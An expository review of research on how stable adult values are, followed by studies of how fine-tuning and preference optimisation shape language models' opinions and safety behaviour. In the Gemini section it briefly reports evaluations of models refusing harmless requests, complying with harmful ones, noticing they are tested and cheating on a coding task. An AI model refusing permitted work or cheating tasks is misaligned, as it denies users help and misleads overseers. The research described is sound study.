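Attitudes to gay rights are the clearest exception to the general stability of adults' attitudes. Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain* reports that 11.6% of Americans thought same-sex couples should have the right to marry in 1988, and 59.2% did by 2016. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (Lee and Mutz, 2018) points out that opinion moved too fast for the change to be caused only by younger generations replacing older ones. All six GSS questions on gay rights showed updating, and those on marriage and on civil liberties for gay people had the highest φ in their subject groups.

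Kiley and Vaisey had predicted this. Gay rights were constantly in the news during the study, and Obama and other leading Democrats switched to supporting same-sex marriage, as did some Republicans. Abortion was also prominent, but most views on it did not change, as one would expect if the signals from each party had stayed the same. So salience seems to stabilise a value while the surrounding signals agree with it and to make change easier once they turn against it, which fits Dinas's finding on politicised homes.

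Gay rights are only one issue, however, and Kiley and Vaisey didn't measure which respondents had heard the leaders' new positions. American politicians can't explain changes abroad, either. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, compared 56 survey items in eight countries between 1981 and 2020, and attitudes to homosexuality had changed the most consistently across them. For each item they calculated

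τ = variation explained by birth year alone / variation explained by birth year and survey year together

A τ near 1 suggests that opinion changes mainly as new generations replace old ones, and a low τ suggests that people within each generation are changing their views. Generational replacement accounted for more of the change on topics that people find hard to discuss, possibly because people rarely hear others' views on them. Heavy news coverage and frequent conversation may therefore have different effects, even though both make an issue salient.

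Support for legalising marijuana also rose quickly in these years, but Kiley and Vaisey found only weak updating on it. They concluded that many people had changed their minds about gay marriage, while opinion on marijuana had shifted mainly because younger generations replaced older ones.

Generational replacement is a doubtful explanation for the rise in support for legalising marijuana. *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data to understand individual belief* (Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey, 2026) reports that support in the GSS rose from roughly 35% in 2006 to nearly 60% less than ten years later. People who turn 18 during a decade make up about a sixth of the adult population by its end. Even if all of them had favoured legalisation, and every adult who died had opposed it, support would have risen by only about 15 points. Support also rose within the panels, which follow the same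 people throughout.

Other researchers have concluded the opposite of Kiley and Vaisey. Felson, Adamczyk and Thomas (2019), in *How and Why Have Attitudes about Cannabis Legalization Changed so Much?*, found that most of the change happened within generations and extended across religious, political and educational groups. *Changing minds* (Lee, 2017) describes a study of GSS data from 1973 to 2014 in which the sociologists Philip Schwadel and Christopher Ellison also found that generational differences did not drive the shift.

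The intercept α may explain the disagreement. If everyone becomes somewhat more favourable to marijuana legalisation between interviews, α rises and φ stays the same, just as the general fall in trust didn't affect the Michigan slopes. So φ can be weak even if nearly everyone's views shifted in the same way. On gay marriage, some people may have changed their views a lot while others kept theirs, whereas on marijuana many people may have changed theirs a little.

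Keskintürk and colleagues looked for a way to check such ideas. They split the average change in opinion into three parts:

average change = share who changed × size of their change × net direction

If everyone who changes moves in the same direction, 80% of people moving by a quarter of a standard deviation produce the same average change as 20% moving by a full one. The team simulated a million panels with different combinations of these quantities and different amounts of survey error, and kept the 911 that most closely matched the marijuana data. Most of those kept showed clear movement towards legalisation, but some had small changes in many people and others had large changes in few, so the team could not tell which had occurred.

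Identifying which individuals had changed was even harder. Keskintürk and colleagues simulated panels that resembled the marijuana data and in which half the people had truly changed. They could correctly identify a median of 43% of those who had changed. Higher reliability and more interviews would raise that share.

### How survey error hides lasting change

Measurement error pulls φ towards .5, because random mistakes look exactly like temporary changes of opinion. Suppose people's true positions have a variance of 1 at the first interview, lasting changes add .1 to that variance before each later interview, and errors add .25 to the variance of the answers at every interview. All real change here is lasting, so φ would be 1 without the errors. With them it is .6, at the top of the range where most GSS items fall. A φ of .6 therefore doesn't mean that most real change is temporary.

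Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge the problem but offer two pieces of evidence that it is limited. First, φ correlated only weakly (.165) across the questions with estimates of how reliably people answer, so poor measurement doesn't seem to be the main reason some items have a low φ. Second, they combined related questions, such as those on abortion, into scales, because averaging several answers cancels out some of the random error. β rose, as expected. φ should also have risen if error had been hiding much lasting change, but it didn't.

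Repeated interviews can also affect the answers. Some respondents may try to repeat what they said last time, and others may start thinking about a subject because an interviewer raised it. Kiley and Vaisey doubt that respondents tried hard to seem consistent, since so many of their answers were inconsistent. An experimenter could investigate this in a language model by asking a saved copy the same question fifty times, but a survey can't do that with a person.

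### The 2021 follow-up

A year later the same two researchers tried a different statistical method. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, used structural equation modelling, which tests how well a proposed set of relationships reproduces the averages, variances and covariances in the data. In its general form, their model was:

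second answer = α₂ + ρ × first answer + U + error

third answer = α₃ + ρ × second answer + U + error

Here U is the person's baseline, and ρ (rho) is how much one answer carries over into the next. If dispositions are settled, ρ is 0. The new method uses data from people who gave the same answer twice and then a different one. These people contribute almost nothing to the 2020 estimates.

Vaisey and Kiley analysed the three panels separately, which gave 536 datasets from the 183 questions. The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71% of them and the active updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Among the questions that appeared in all three panels, 69 favoured settled dispositions every time. Only three, on reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home, favoured updating every time. Social and religious behaviour again showed the most updating, and views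 on gender, civil liberties and trust showed the least.

The follow-up uses the same respondents and questions, so it tests the 2020 statistics but adds no new evidence about people. Splitting the panels also made rare changes harder to detect, which may have increased the share of settled results. Support for marijuana legalisation showed updating in at least one panel, which is another reason to doubt that generational replacement explains most of its rise.

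With the new method, Vaisey and Kiley also tried an even simpler model, with no updating and no change in the average answer between interviews. It fitted 83% of the datasets acceptably by a conventional standard. So for most questions there was probably no large shared shift for the intercept to absorb, and marijuana is more of an exception than a sign that the 2020 results are generally wrong.

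Both studies follow each person for only four years. If a different 1% of adults permanently changed their view on some question every two years, 15% would have changed it after thirty years. Such slow change would barely show up in a short panel. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six longer-running panels to challenge the conclusion that adults rarely change.

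## Adult surroundings and value change

*Change in personal culture over the life course*, by the sociologist Philipp Lersch, uses 428 measures of attitudes, values and habits from six household panel surveys, two from Britain and one each from Germany, Switzerland, Australia and the United States. Depending on the question, people answered between 3 and 18 times over 3 to 36 years.

Lersch proposed a "life course adaption model". Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, set out its equation, which in outline is:

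answer = starting point + yearly drift × years + passing influences

Each person has their own starting point, which reflects childhood and everything else that happened before the first interview, and their own rate of drift, which reflects later experiences such as a new job or a move to another city. Experiences can also have delayed effects. For example, a woman's childhood might change her views on family life only once she has children. If everyone's drift were zero, this would be the settled dispositions model.

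The new model fitted best for 297 of the 428 measures. The settled dispositions model fitted best for 112, the active updating model fitted best for none, and 19 were inconclusive. But the lasting changes were small, averaging about .07 standard deviations in ten years. Forty years at that rate would move someone from the median to about the 61st percentile.

A four-year panel can miss slow, lasting change. If a man's view drifts by .02 standard deviations a year, it moves by .08 in four years and .4 in twenty, while careless answers and passing moods typically shift each answer by .5 in either panel. These models work with variances, which depend on the square of the distance, so his drift is 25 times as large relative to the noise in the longer panel. More interviews also help. When Edelmann and colleagues dropped each person's last interview, the estimated share of lasting change fell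 for nearly every question.

They also measured how much adult change matters compared with the differences people already had:

ω = variance from lasting change / (variance from lasting change + variance from stable differences)

Across 609 questions from seven panels, the median ω was .094 and the highest was .26. It was lowest for subjects such as religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties, and highest for life satisfaction, personal finances and confidence in particular leaders. In the latter group, what people were judging had often changed too.

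Edelmann and colleagues infer that most differences between adults probably come from experiences before age 18. They can't establish this from ω, because a man who lost his faith at 40 and joined a panel at 45 counts as having a stable difference from his neighbours. When someone changes her mind and then changes it back ten years later, the straight-line model treats most of that change as noise. Both limits, which Edelmann and colleagues acknowledge, make adult change look less important than it is.

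### The Bennington women

The long panels show that adults drift, but not why. The best-known study of a new environment changing people's politics took place at Bennington, a recently opened women's college in rural Vermont. Most of its students came from wealthy, conservative families, and few of its teachers were conservative. The psychologist Theodore Newcomb joined the faculty in 1934 and began measuring the students' political views. He found that the women became steadily more liberal during their years there, and that those who changed most were the most involved in college life and the most respected by their classmates (Converse, 1994, *Theodore Mead Newcomb*).

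The women were also at college during the Depression and the New Deal, so they might have become more liberal anywhere. Student notes from 2008 on *Political Attitudes over the Lifespan*, the 1991 book by Duane Alwin, Ronald Cohen and Newcomb about the study, give some evidence against that. The women moved left as they went through college, whichever year they had entered, whereas a national trend alone would have affected new students as much as those about to graduate. Students outside social science changed too, and women tended to name more liberal classmates as their closer friends. So the social life of a small, isolated college probably changed the women's views more than any course did.

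Even so, about 60% of the students from conservative families stayed Republican, while about 90% of those from liberal families stayed liberal. The women were much more likely to keep the political values they arrived with when those values matched their surroundings, but most kept them even when they didn't match.

Newcomb returned to the women around 1960, when they were middle-aged. Converse calls the stability of their views impressive and reports that it was as clear for those who had become liberal at college as for those who had arrived liberal. Their case shows that a value acquired at twenty can last as well as one from home. In the Michigan panel, by contrast, seniors who had already left their parents' party were much less steady over the next eight years. The Bennington converts had an advantage because they had spent up to four years among people who encouraged their new views,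 and they were past their teens when the follow-up period began.

A third round followed in the 1980s. The researchers expected to reach about 400 of the women by telephone, according to Grantome, a database of research grants. Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb found that the women were still more liberal than other American women of similar age and education about fifty years after entering the college.

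Newcomb thought the women's later friends and husbands helped explain why their new politics lasted. Many had married men who shared those politics, and then lived among people who gave them little reason to change back. But a woman with firm liberal convictions was probably more likely to marry a liberal, and might have kept her convictions whomever she married. Her husband's politics could have helped her keep her convictions, reflected how firm they already were, or both. Separating these effects would require comparing women who were equally committed at graduation but whose husbands' politics differed for reasons unrelated to the women's own.

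In 1964, the Freedom Summer campaign recruited mostly white northern students to register Black voters in Mississippi, at considerable risk. *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (McAdam, 1989) compared 212 people who went with 118 who applied but did not go. Their application forms showed that the two groups had been similar in many ways beforehand. The volunteers were much more politically active afterwards than those who had not gone, and the difference lasted over the long term.

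Because everyone in the study had applied, an existing interest in activism can't explain the whole difference. Those who withdrew may still have been less committed, or had parents who objected. The most active volunteers were those who kept in touch with others from that summer, which raises the same question as the Bennington marriages. McAdam also measured activity more than belief, and a person can hold a value for decades without being politically active.

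### Choosing a setting and being changed by it

Researchers distinguish selection, in which people enter settings that already fit their values, from socialisation, in which a setting moves people's values towards its own. Both produce police officers who value obedience more than other people do, so a survey of serving officers can't separate the two processes.

Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014), in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, separated them by measuring people at the start of a new life and again later:

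selection = newcomers' average at the start − average of a comparison group

socialisation = newcomers' average later − newcomers' average at the start

The researchers used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, which include security, conformity, power, benevolence (care for people close to oneself) and self-direction (independent thought and action). People rate how important each value is to them. The researchers subtract each person's average rating so that the scores reflect priorities rather than a tendency to rate everything highly.

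The first group was 39 police trainees in England, who completed the values survey in their second week of training, before they had worked alongside experienced officers. They already valued conformity and power more, and self-direction less, than other Britons aged 19 to 44. Nine months later, after some of them had made arrests, none of these values had changed significantly. The small changes in conformity and self-direction were in the opposite direction to those socialisation would produce. But with only 39 people, the study could reliably detect only changes of about half a standard deviation or more.

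The second group was 131 psychology students and 65 business students at an English university. At the start of their degrees, business students rated power 1.19 points higher on a nine-point scale than psychology students did. Two years later the difference was about 1.09. Bardi and colleagues also questioned 107 people who intended to study one of the two subjects but wouldn't start for another 8 to 11 months, and among them the difference was 1.29. So business students apparently valued power more before they started their degrees, and studying business did not widen the gap.

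The one hint of socialisation was that psychology students who were considering a career in management by their third year valued power more than they had in their first. But Bardi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the students' career plans had caused this change or resulted from it.

The third group was 151 Polish migrants to Britain, who answered within three months of arriving and again 9 and 18 months later. On six of the eight values where the two countries differed, the new arrivals leaned further toward British priorities than people in Poland did. Over the next 18 months, the overall difference between their values and Britons' fell by about half, from an effect size of .31 to .16. Bardi and colleagues conclude that socialisation depends on how much of a person's life changes. Migrants have to change almost everything at once, while police trainees can keep the same home and friends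 and satisfy a love of independence at weekends.

This idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. When the researchers tested each value separately, only self-direction and power changed significantly. Self-direction began close to the British average and rose past it. The migrants had arrived valuing power less than either Britons or Poles, so they became more like both as they came to value it more. Perhaps people who have just emigrated care unusually little about status and then return to normal. Following a group of Poles who stayed at home over the same 18 months would have helped to rule this out. The three studies also differed in length and number of participants, so their results may differ for reasons other than how much of the participants' lives changed.

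Lersch's explanation of slow drift, that new roles and surroundings cause it, faces a more direct test in Keskintürk (2024), in *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*. Keskintürk used four long-running surveys from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom to study six events: marriage, the end of a marriage, a first child, a first job, unemployment and retirement. The method, difference-in-differences, compares people with themselves and with others:

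effect of marrying = change among people who married − change among people who did not

Subtracting the second change removes any trend that affected everyone. Across 40 measures of political beliefs and preferences, none of the six events had a substantive effect. The results did not depend on people's age at the time or their interest in politics.

However, if people move towards their spouses' politics, some will move left and others right, so the average effect could be zero even if every marriage had an effect. Newcomb's account of the Bennington women concerns whom they married, which Keskintürk's comparison leaves out. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that marriage or retirement in itself doesn't make people conservative, but weak evidence against the influence of a particular husband or workplace.

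Selection makes causes harder to identify, but it helps with forecasting. If people choose surroundings that agree with their values, someone's values at eighteen help predict the influences she will meet at thirty, many of which will support what she already believes. Adult values may therefore be stable partly because these choices protect them. Bardi and colleagues call for research on transitions that people don't choose, where this protection would be weaker.

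### How stable Schwartz's values are

The same three studies show how well people kept their rank on each value. The table gives the correlations between the first and last interviews.

| Group | People | Interval | Range across the ten values | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police trainees | 39 | 9 months | .12 to .82 | .63 |
| Psychology students | 131 | 2 years | .34 to .58 | .49 |
| Business students | 65 | 2 years | .40 to .63 | .53 |
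| Polish migrants | 151 | 18 months | .50 to .69 | .61 |

The .12 correlation is for security among the police trainees, whose next lowest correlation is .53. Bardi and colleagues suggest that security became more important to some trainees and less important to others, because police work protects public safety but endangers the officer. The group average barely changed, much as with obedience in the example of Ana and Eve.

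These correlations look low compared with those for political loyalties. In *Evidence of the Long-Term Persistence of Adults' Political Predispositions*, Sears and Funk (1999) followed 1,272 highly intelligent Americans from about age 30 to retirement. Their party identification and ideology correlated at about .80 between interviews at least ten years apart and at .65 over the full 37 years.

Measurement error probably explains part of the contrast. Only a few questions measure each Schwartz value, and most of the reliability estimates in the student samples were between .44 and .78. Unreliable answers lower a correlation much as they flattened the Michigan slopes. If a scale's reliability is .6 both times, an observed correlation of .5 corresponds to a true correlation of about .83. People's priorities may be much steadier than the table suggests. The students were also younger, mostly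 18 or 19 at the start, while Sears and Funk's participants were already about 30.

Sears and Funk found a correlation of .65 over the whole period. If each answer depended only on the one before, three steps of .80 would give a lower correlation of .80 × .80 × .80, or .51. We would expect this difference if temporary influences and survey errors lower every correlation but don't build up over time. Sears and Funk warn that the party system was fairly steady for most of those years, so their participants' loyalties may not have been challenged much.

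*Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* used other value scales and found rank-order stability over three years nearly as high as for personality traits. Longer records for Schwartz's values are rare. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, which adds 11 years of Dutch data, reports that most earlier panels covered between three months and three years. One exception is *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023), which studied a group of German peace activists and a representative sample of Germans. It found that values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than before adulthood.

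In *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (2025), which covers ages 18 to 75, older people on average gave more weight to tradition, conformity and security than younger people did, and less to openness to change. This alone doesn't prove that people become more traditional as they age. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* points out that older generations have had more time for personal events, but have also lived through different public events from younger ones.

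Values also tend to change together. Schwartz arranged his ten values in a circle, with compatible ones adjacent and conflicting ones opposite. In four panels, *The structure of intraindividual value change* found that when one value became more important to someone, compatible values rose slightly and conflicting ones fell. Some of this could come from the scoring method, because when values are scored against a person's own average, raising one lowers the rest. But if the pattern is real, an experience that strengthens someone's ambition could weaken their concern for others even if nothing in the experience discouraged that concern.

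### Age and openness to change

Researchers have proposed several accounts of how age affects persistence. The impressionable-years hypothesis holds that people are unusually open to influence in their late teens and early twenties, and much less so afterwards. The increasing-persistence account holds that openness declines gradually throughout life. The lifelong-openness account holds that people are about equally capable of change at every age, and that older people seem fixed only because less happens to challenge them.

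The Bennington study fits the impressionable-years hypothesis well, as the women changed at college and then held steady for decades. So does the Michigan panel, where most of the drift from parents happened between 18 and 26. Jennings and Stoker (2004), in *Social Trust and Civic Engagement across Time and Generations*, found a similar pattern in those families for trust in other people, which was unstable in early adulthood and then became more stable. In the General Social Survey, though, youth made a consistent difference for only a minority of questions, so there may not be one impressionable period for all values.

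Some evidence suggests that openness declines gradually. Sears and Funk found that political attitudes kept strengthening throughout adulthood, which would be surprising if they had set by 25. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* found that stability increased with age on some scales. Smallenbroek and colleagues found slower development in adults, which would fit either a gradual decline in openness or a sharp drop in the twenties followed by a little further change.

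Lersch found that adults changed on most of his measures, which supports the view that people stay open to change throughout life. Older people also made more of the lasting changes on a few questions in the General Social Survey. But the fact that older people can change doesn't mean they change as easily as the young.

Sears (1990), in *Whither Political Socialization Research?*, explains why the dispute is hard to settle. People change when the pressure to change outweighs their resistance, so a stable attitude may be strongly held or may never have been challenged. Young adults often face more pressure than their parents, so comparing how much each group changes doesn't show which is more resistant.

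A fair test would apply the same pressure at different ages. Keskintürk's comparison of people who went through the same event at different ages comes close, but the events had little average effect at any age, so it can't show who would have resisted a stronger influence. Migration might work better because it disrupts much of life at any age. But Bardi and colleagues' migrants were nearly all between 20 and 40, and people willing to emigrate at 60 may already be unusually open to change.

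## How a model's opinions form and shift during post-training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, investigated which stage of post-training gives a model its opinions. They saved a copy of the model (a checkpoint) every few hundred training steps and questioned each copy. They concluded that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) sets the model's opinions and that preference optimisation, as developers usually do it, rarely changes them. Their results support the first claim well, but the second is too strong.

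### Turning answers into numbers

Bhatia and colleagues based their questions on PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for chatbots. They used GPT-4o to reword the prompts as questions and filter out those that didn't involve values. They kept 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. One question is whether we should close the gates and stop immigration.

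Each checkpoint answers each of the 550 questions five times. GPT-4o then estimates the probabilities that each answer supports the topic, opposes it or is neutral. These three probabilities, each averaged over the 250 answers on a topic, are the model's measured value on that topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged 25,000 of the answers and chose the same label as GPT-4o 93% of the time.

Drift magnitude is the change in one of the three numbers over a stage of training:

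drift magnitude = probability at the end − probability at the start

Suppose a model's answers on immigration are .45 supportive, .35 neutral and .20 opposed before SFT, and .22, .73 and .05 afterwards. The drift magnitudes are −.23, +.38 and −.15. They always sum to zero, so a model that becomes more neutral must become less supportive, less opposed or both.

Drift time is how early the change happens:

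drift time = steps needed to get close to the peak or low point / total steps

"Close" means within the 95% confidence interval. If neutrality peaks at .75, with an interval from .70 to .80, and first reaches .70 at step 540 of 6,000, the drift time is .09.

### The opinions in ordinary fine-tuning data

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of Meta's Llama-3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen-3 on two popular datasets. From WildChat, they used about 256,000 English examples of real conversations between people and chatbots. From Alpaca, they used about 47,000 instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions.

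The models still acquired opinions. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutrality of Llama-3-3B, the smallest model, by .38, with a drift time of .09. Alpaca raised the same model's neutrality by only .01 and its support for immigration by .15. Other topics and models showed a similar contrast. The change under WildChat may have been faster than .09 suggests, because the researchers saved a checkpoint only every 500 steps in a run of about 6,000.

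The likely cause is who wrote the answers. WildChat's came from GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides, and 62% of the neutral answers the researchers sampled from WildChat were refusals. In Alpaca, 67% of the examples were supportive. So each model probably picked up the habits of an older model without anyone intending it.

Such habits are hard to filter out. In Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on responses to 10,000 prompts. The resulting model often doubted that the year was really 2026 when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but mostly didn't when they came from the training data for Olmo 3, which other models had written. Deleting the 734 prompts for which either set's response mentioned a date from the Gemini data had almost no effect on the doubts, but replacing just those responses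 with the Olmo versions removed them. Both methods make a trait less prominent in the data, but replacement also adds examples that contradict it.

### Preference optimisation on ordinary data

Bhatia and colleagues next compared three methods of training their fine-tuned models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, each with about 61,000 pairs of responses.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) first trains a reward model on the pairs. The language model then writes its own answers, and training adjusts it to maximise

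reward − β × distance from the SFT model

The distance is how far the model's word probabilities have moved since SFT, so the second term discourages large changes from the SFT model, and β sets how strongly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model. It minimises

−log σ(β × [gain of preferred response − gain of rejected response])

A response's gain is the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the SFT model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response's gain increases relative to the rejected response's gain.

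Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the comparison with the SFT model. It scores each response by its average log probability per token, and trains the model to score the preferred response above the rejected one by a set margin.

Bhatia and colleagues describe the result as "minimal to no value drift". These are their figures for the change in neutrality after training on UltraFeedback, following SFT on WildChat:

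| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −.05 | −.13 | −.10 |
| Immigration | −.10 | −.12 | −.17 |
| Climate change | −.18 | −.10 | −.24 |

A change of −.24 is more than minimal. In the same run, support for action on climate change rose by .27, nearly twice the rise in support for immigration after training on Alpaca. A shift of .05 on 50 questions could easily be noise, but all nine changes are in the same direction. UltraFeedback may favour answers that take a position over answers that begin by disclaiming any opinion. If so, preference optimisation would have undone some of the effect of training on WildChat.

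For immigration we can estimate how much it undid. SFT had added .38 to neutrality, and SimPO took away .17:

share remaining = (.38 − .17) / .38 = .55

The share is .68 for DPO and .74 for PPO. Later training kept most of the change SFT had made, but a developer who relied on the phrase "minimal to no" would be surprised to lose nearly half of it.

### Widening the value gap

Why didn't preference optimisation change more? Bhatia and colleagues blame a small value gap, meaning that the preferred and rejected responses in a pair usually take much the same stance. They measure the gap as the distance between the two sets of stance probabilities. If the preferred response is .1 supportive, .8 neutral and .1 opposed, and the rejected one is .2, .7 and .1, the gap is

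√(.1² + .1² + 0²) = .14

The largest possible gap, between outright support and outright opposition, is √2, or about 1.41. Most pairs in both standard datasets have small gaps, and many differ only in style or tone. Training on two neutral answers, one better written than the other, does little to make the model less neutral.

To test this, the researchers had another model write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained once with the supportive responses marked as preferred and once with the labels reversed. The table gives the change in the preferred stance for Llama-3-3B after WildChat.

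| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | .00 | +.53 | +.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +.08 | +.46 | +.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −.01 | +.84 | +.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +.01 | +.90 | .00 |
| Climate action | Support | +.05 | +.44 | +.24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | +.04 | +.57 | +.02 |
| Racism | Support | .00 | −.07 | +.02 |
| Racism | Oppose | +.07 | +.15 | +.04 |

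The effect of DPO depends on the value gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Training on UltraFeedback raised support for immigration by .02 and for climate action by .01, compared with .53 and .44 here. Preference optimisation can therefore overwrite opinions learned in SFT when the two responses in a pair express different opinions on the issue.

Bhatia and colleagues add that DPO strongly amplifies a stance the model already leans towards but moves it only partway towards one it rarely takes. Their result on abortion contradicts this, because the probability of opposing abortion rose by .90, so it must have started at .10 or below and ended at .90 or above. The claim fits Qwen-3-4B better on immigration, where support rose by .56 when training favoured it and opposition rose by only .16 when training favoured that.

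Racism is the exception, since rewarding racist responses did not make the model more racist. Pretraining may have given the model an aversion to racism that this amount of DPO couldn't change, or the model that wrote the preference pairs may have made weak arguments for racism. The stance figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

The value gap explains less about PPO and SimPO. On immigration and climate change, both methods raised support at least as much with UltraFeedback as with the pairs written to raise it. SimPO raised support for climate action by .27 with UltraFeedback and by .24 with the pairs written for that purpose. UltraFeedback has more than six times as many pairs, which may have made up for the weaker signal in each.

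The three methods are also hard to compare because their learning rates differed. Bhatia and colleagues followed published recommendations, so DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. They attribute PPO's stability to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and weakening that penalty did allow more drift. They suspected that the margin explained SimPO's results, but changing it made little difference. SimPO's much lower learning rate is a more obvious explanation. The experiment shows what a developer would get from the usual settings, but it doesn't establish that DPO is inherently better at changing opinions.

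PPO had larger effects in some of the other runs, lowering support for gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights by as much as 0.53 when training favoured opposition. The article prints identical magnitudes for two different models in these runs, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

The comparison between SFT and preference optimisation has a similar weakness. SFT always came first, and its learning rate was 40 times that of PPO and SimPO. Its large effect might come from its position, the method or the higher learning rate, so the study can't show that training a value early protects it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) reports that later SFT on harmless, unrelated examples erased up to 88% of a behaviour that earlier SFT had taught, which is a reason to doubt that early training protects values. Opinions from SFT may last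 through preference optimisation mainly because it usually puts little pressure on them.

### What a stance leaves out

The neutral category includes both flat refusals and essays that set out both sides. Some answers combine a disclaimer with an opinion. Asked whether schools should teach children about gender identities, the WildChat-trained Llama-3-8B said it had no personal opinions and then explained why they should. When neutrality rises by .38, the model may have become more balanced, or it may have learned to open with a stock disclaimer.

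The measure also ignores the reasons for a stance. As Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge, it treats opposition to immigration on economic grounds the same as opposition on cultural grounds, though the values behind them differ. Because the immigration score is an average, it can also hide changes that cancel out, such as more support for refugees and less for migrant workers.

The values a model expresses can also vary with the form of its answer. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2026) compared the values that five models expressed in short and long answers and found only a weak correlation. Bhatia and colleagues capped answers at 256 tokens, so their results may not carry over to a model writing a long policy report.

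A model's stated opinions may not match its behavior. A model that declines to take sides on immigration might still give worse help to someone applying for asylum than to someone campaigning against asylum. Researchers could test this by giving the model both tasks and comparing the quality of its work.

### Safety behaviour in Gemini and Olmo

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (June 2026), by Josh Engels and colleagues, covers a wider range of behaviour. The researchers took pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them SFT on Gemini's own data, and compared them with the finished models, which had also been through reinforcement learning and other training. They measured how often the models refused harmless requests, complied with harmful ones, chose wrongly in ethical dilemmas, noticed they were being tested, or cheated when asked to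 speed up a program. They also ran both versions on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users.

The SFT-only models and the finished ones behaved similarly across these tests, which surprised the researchers. The result agrees with Bhatia and colleagues' main finding and extends it from opinions to behavior, in far more capable models. But Engels and colleagues caution against applying the result to other model families, and say it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

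One reader of the post asked how the models scored after pretraining alone. Without those scores, the comparison shows that the stages after SFT changed little, but it doesn't show how much SFT itself contributed, because some of the behaviour may have been there before SFT. Another reader suggested that Google's later safety training might be weak, or that the tests might not detect what it changes. If the training is weak, a developer with more effective reinforcement learning could get a different result.

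*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a study from the AI safety research training programme MATS, tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model after each training stage on 43,960 queries. Each query set two values against each other, and the study ranked 265 values by how often they won. The ranking changed most during the SFT that taught the model to follow instructions and during DPO, which came later, and least during reinforcement learning. SFT raised safety-related values in the ranking, but DPO lowered them again, so the finished model didn't give safety much priority.

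MATS suggests that reinforcement learning changed little because it rewarded only answers that a program could check. A reward for a correct sum is the same whether the model is cautious or reckless, so it has no value gap. The same might be true of much of Gemini's later training. Preference pairs that favour helpful answers over refusals are directly relevant to safety, but their effect on it varies. The 2026 paper *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* reports that safety gains in models that carry out tasks survived later training for helpfulness, whereas most earlier work had found such gains easy to undo.

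## Models with the same opinions but different training histories

Bhatia and colleagues tracked how each stage of post-training changed a model's opinions, but not how easily further training could change the finished model's opinions. That could depend on the model's training history as well as its current opinions. One model might give Democratic answers because every stage of its training favoured them, and another because its last stage reversed an earlier Republican lean. If further training changes the second model more easily, a developer who tests only the models' current opinions will miss the difference.

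In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with known histories. Their experiment is the closest counterpart in models to the Michigan panel's study of parental stability. Liu's team could set the message at every stage, whereas the Michigan researchers had to infer from parents' answers how consistent a message the children had heard.

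### Mixing two groups' answers

The training data came from multiple-choice questions the Pew Research Center asked American adults between 2017 and 2021. Liu and colleagues kept the questions on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the middle of the scale. That left 200 questions for Democrats and Republicans, 156 for college graduates and people with no education beyond high school, and 104 for evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They held out half of each set and trained on 25 reworded versions of each question in the other half, which made 2,500 training examples for the party questions.

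They then prepared eleven versions of the data, all with the same questions. The share of examples that used Democratic answers as the training signal rose from 0% in the first version to 100% in the last, in steps of 10 percentage points. The other examples used Republican answers.

Three training methods used these data. SFT trained the model to give the chosen answer. DPO trained it to prefer one party's answer to the other's, so every pair had a clear value gap. The third method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a form of reinforcement learning. The model generates eight answers to a question, and an answer scores zero unless it picks the target option, which is the Democratic one in the chosen share of cases. Training makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

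advantage = (answer's score − average score of the eight) / spread of the eight scores

The researchers trained the base versions of three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, along five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. SFT had to come first because the base models had no measurable opinions until SFT trained them to answer the questions. Before that, they chose the first option on about 95% or more of the questions, regardless of its content.

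### Exaggerated majorities

The agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match one group, leaving out answers that match neither:

agreement = Democratic answers / (Democratic answers + Republican answers)

The amplification score is how far the model exaggerates the majority in its training data. When most of the examples are Democratic, it is

amplification = agreement − Democratic share of the examples

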